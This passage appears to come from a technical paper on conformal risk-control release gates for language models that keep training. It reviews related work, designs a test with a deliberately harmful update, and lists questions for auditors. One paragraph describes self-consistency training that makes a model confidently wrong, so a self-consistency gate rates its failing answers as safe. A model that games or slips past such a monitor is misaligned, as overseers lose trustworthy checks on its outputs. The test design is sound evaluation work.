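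Related work from 2026 mostly avoids the problem of a changing model. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, study a threshold that an operator recomputes as calibration data accumulate. With 500 calibration cases and a 10% limit, the standard method has a 48% chance of choosing a threshold whose true error rate is above the limit. They subtract a correction from the limit so that, with high probability, the true error rate stays within the limit for every recomputed threshold. If they allow a 10% chance that this guarantee fails, the correction is 3.4 points after 1,000 cases, so the observed error rate must be 6.6% or lower. They also prove that the correction can't shrink faster than √(ln ln n / n), where n is the number of cases, without the risk eventually exceeding the limit.

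The proof by Hultberg and colleagues requires independent calibration cases and a loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious, which a release gate doesn't provide. They tested the method on simulated data and images with fixed models, and list online model updates as future work. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* also assumes that the model and its sampling procedure stay fixed.

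Two other papers deal with training but certify something other than a release threshold. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) considers a series of models, each optimised further than the last. For any answer, it caps the ratio of the new model's probability to that of a trusted earlier model, and it uses calibration data to choose the cap. *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) uses separate calibration data to certify the risk of the updates that a training process accepts.

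### A decisive test

A better experiment would keep the answers in the order the model produced them, use each question once, and include an update known to be harmful. The design below uses the worked example, where the limit is 20% and the threshold initially fails 10% of the time and releases half of the answers.

Each run would have 4,000 questions, the length of the longest published live run, with ordinary LoRA updates throughout and the planted update halfway through. Programs can generate enough fresh mathematics problems with checkable answers. Fresh questions matter because, as *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026) explains, reusing old test items on a model that has adapted since its last test invalidates the proof unless a separate bound covers the reuse.

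The harmful update should make the model more confident as it gets worse, because that is the hardest case for a gate based on self-consistency. Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer can have this effect. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way learned to give "0" as its final answer to unrelated science questions. All its attempts agreed, so a self-consistency score would have rated those answers as safe as possible. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports a similar collapse: accuracy on held-out questions fell just as the model's agreement with itself jumped.

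The researchers could save versions at several points during this harmful training, measure each one's failure rate at the certified threshold on separate questions, and pick three with rates near 15%, 25% and 35%. The 15% version is worse than before but still within the limit, so it tests whether the method revokes certificates unnecessarily. The 25% version is over the limit, but the running risk wouldn't reveal it, since after 1,000 releases at 10% and 1,000 at 25% the running risk is only 17.5%. A fourth group of runs should have no planted update.

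The gate doesn't influence training in this setup, so the researchers can replay each saved run through every version of the method. At minimum, they should compare no resets, resets on a fixed schedule, and resets triggered by an alarm process, each with a drift budget of zero and with one estimated from earlier pilot runs. The scheduled resets shouldn't coincide with the planted update, since an operator wouldn't know in advance when harm would occur.

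A few runs would show whether resets help. After the update to 35%, a gate that never resets would release about 350 failing answers, compared with about 45 for one with an alarm process that regularly starts new gamblers. Estimating the probability of an unsafe certification takes more runs. If none occurs in 29 independent runs, the probability is below 10% with 95% confidence, and showing that it is below 5% takes 59 runs. At the speed of the HEAD-QA run, 29 runs would take about 885 GPU-hours. These runs must include some thresholds that are unsafe from the start, with failure rates just over the limit, because a test with only safe thresholds can't produce a false certificate.

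For every run, the researchers should report:

- the failure rate at the deployed threshold for each version of the model, measured on separate questions, together with the running risk from the first release onwards;
- how many failing answers the gate released between the harmful update and the moment it closed;
- the share of answers released, and the share of time without a certificate, with runs that released nothing listed separately;
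- the number of resets, including those that followed harmless updates;
- the largest measured change in the failure rate within an epoch, next to the declared drift budget.

### Questions for an auditor

An auditor who has to judge a claim that a certificate holds during training could ask the following questions.

1. Which versions of the model produced the evidence, and which version is in service now? If they differ, the operator needs a drift budget that covers the difference.
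2. Is this a new certificate or a record of good results? *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) makes this distinction about its own tests on unfamiliar tools. The failure rates there were encouraging, but the paper says the original certificate doesn't extend to the new tools.
3. What evidence supports the drift budget? *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) argues that a theorem about drift is useful only if someone can audit its constants. It compares failure rates between periods to see how strongly they respond to measured drift. An operator who declares a budget of zero should have to justify it in the same way.
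4. Did the test include an update that made the model worse, and did the answers stay in their original order?
5. How many separate training runs and distinct questions are behind the result? Shuffling the same answers again adds to neither number.
6. When does the count of violations begin, and how many answers had the gate released by then? The auditor should ask for the full curve of the running risk, including the part before counting began.
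7. Who or what decides that an answer is correct? *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) certifies that one answer is the model's dominant answer, and warns that a confidently mistaken model will quickly get a certificate for a wrong one. A release certificate needs verdicts from outside the model.
8. What do the rival methods promise? *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) lists what each competing method certifies before comparing their results. A method that promises only a good long-run average will naturally look bad in a test of every round.
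9. Who receives the failures? In the live MATH run, the gate met its 40% limit overall, but 49% of the answers it released to the hardest problems were wrong. A hospital could meet a 5% cap in the same way while failing most of the patients with a rare condition.
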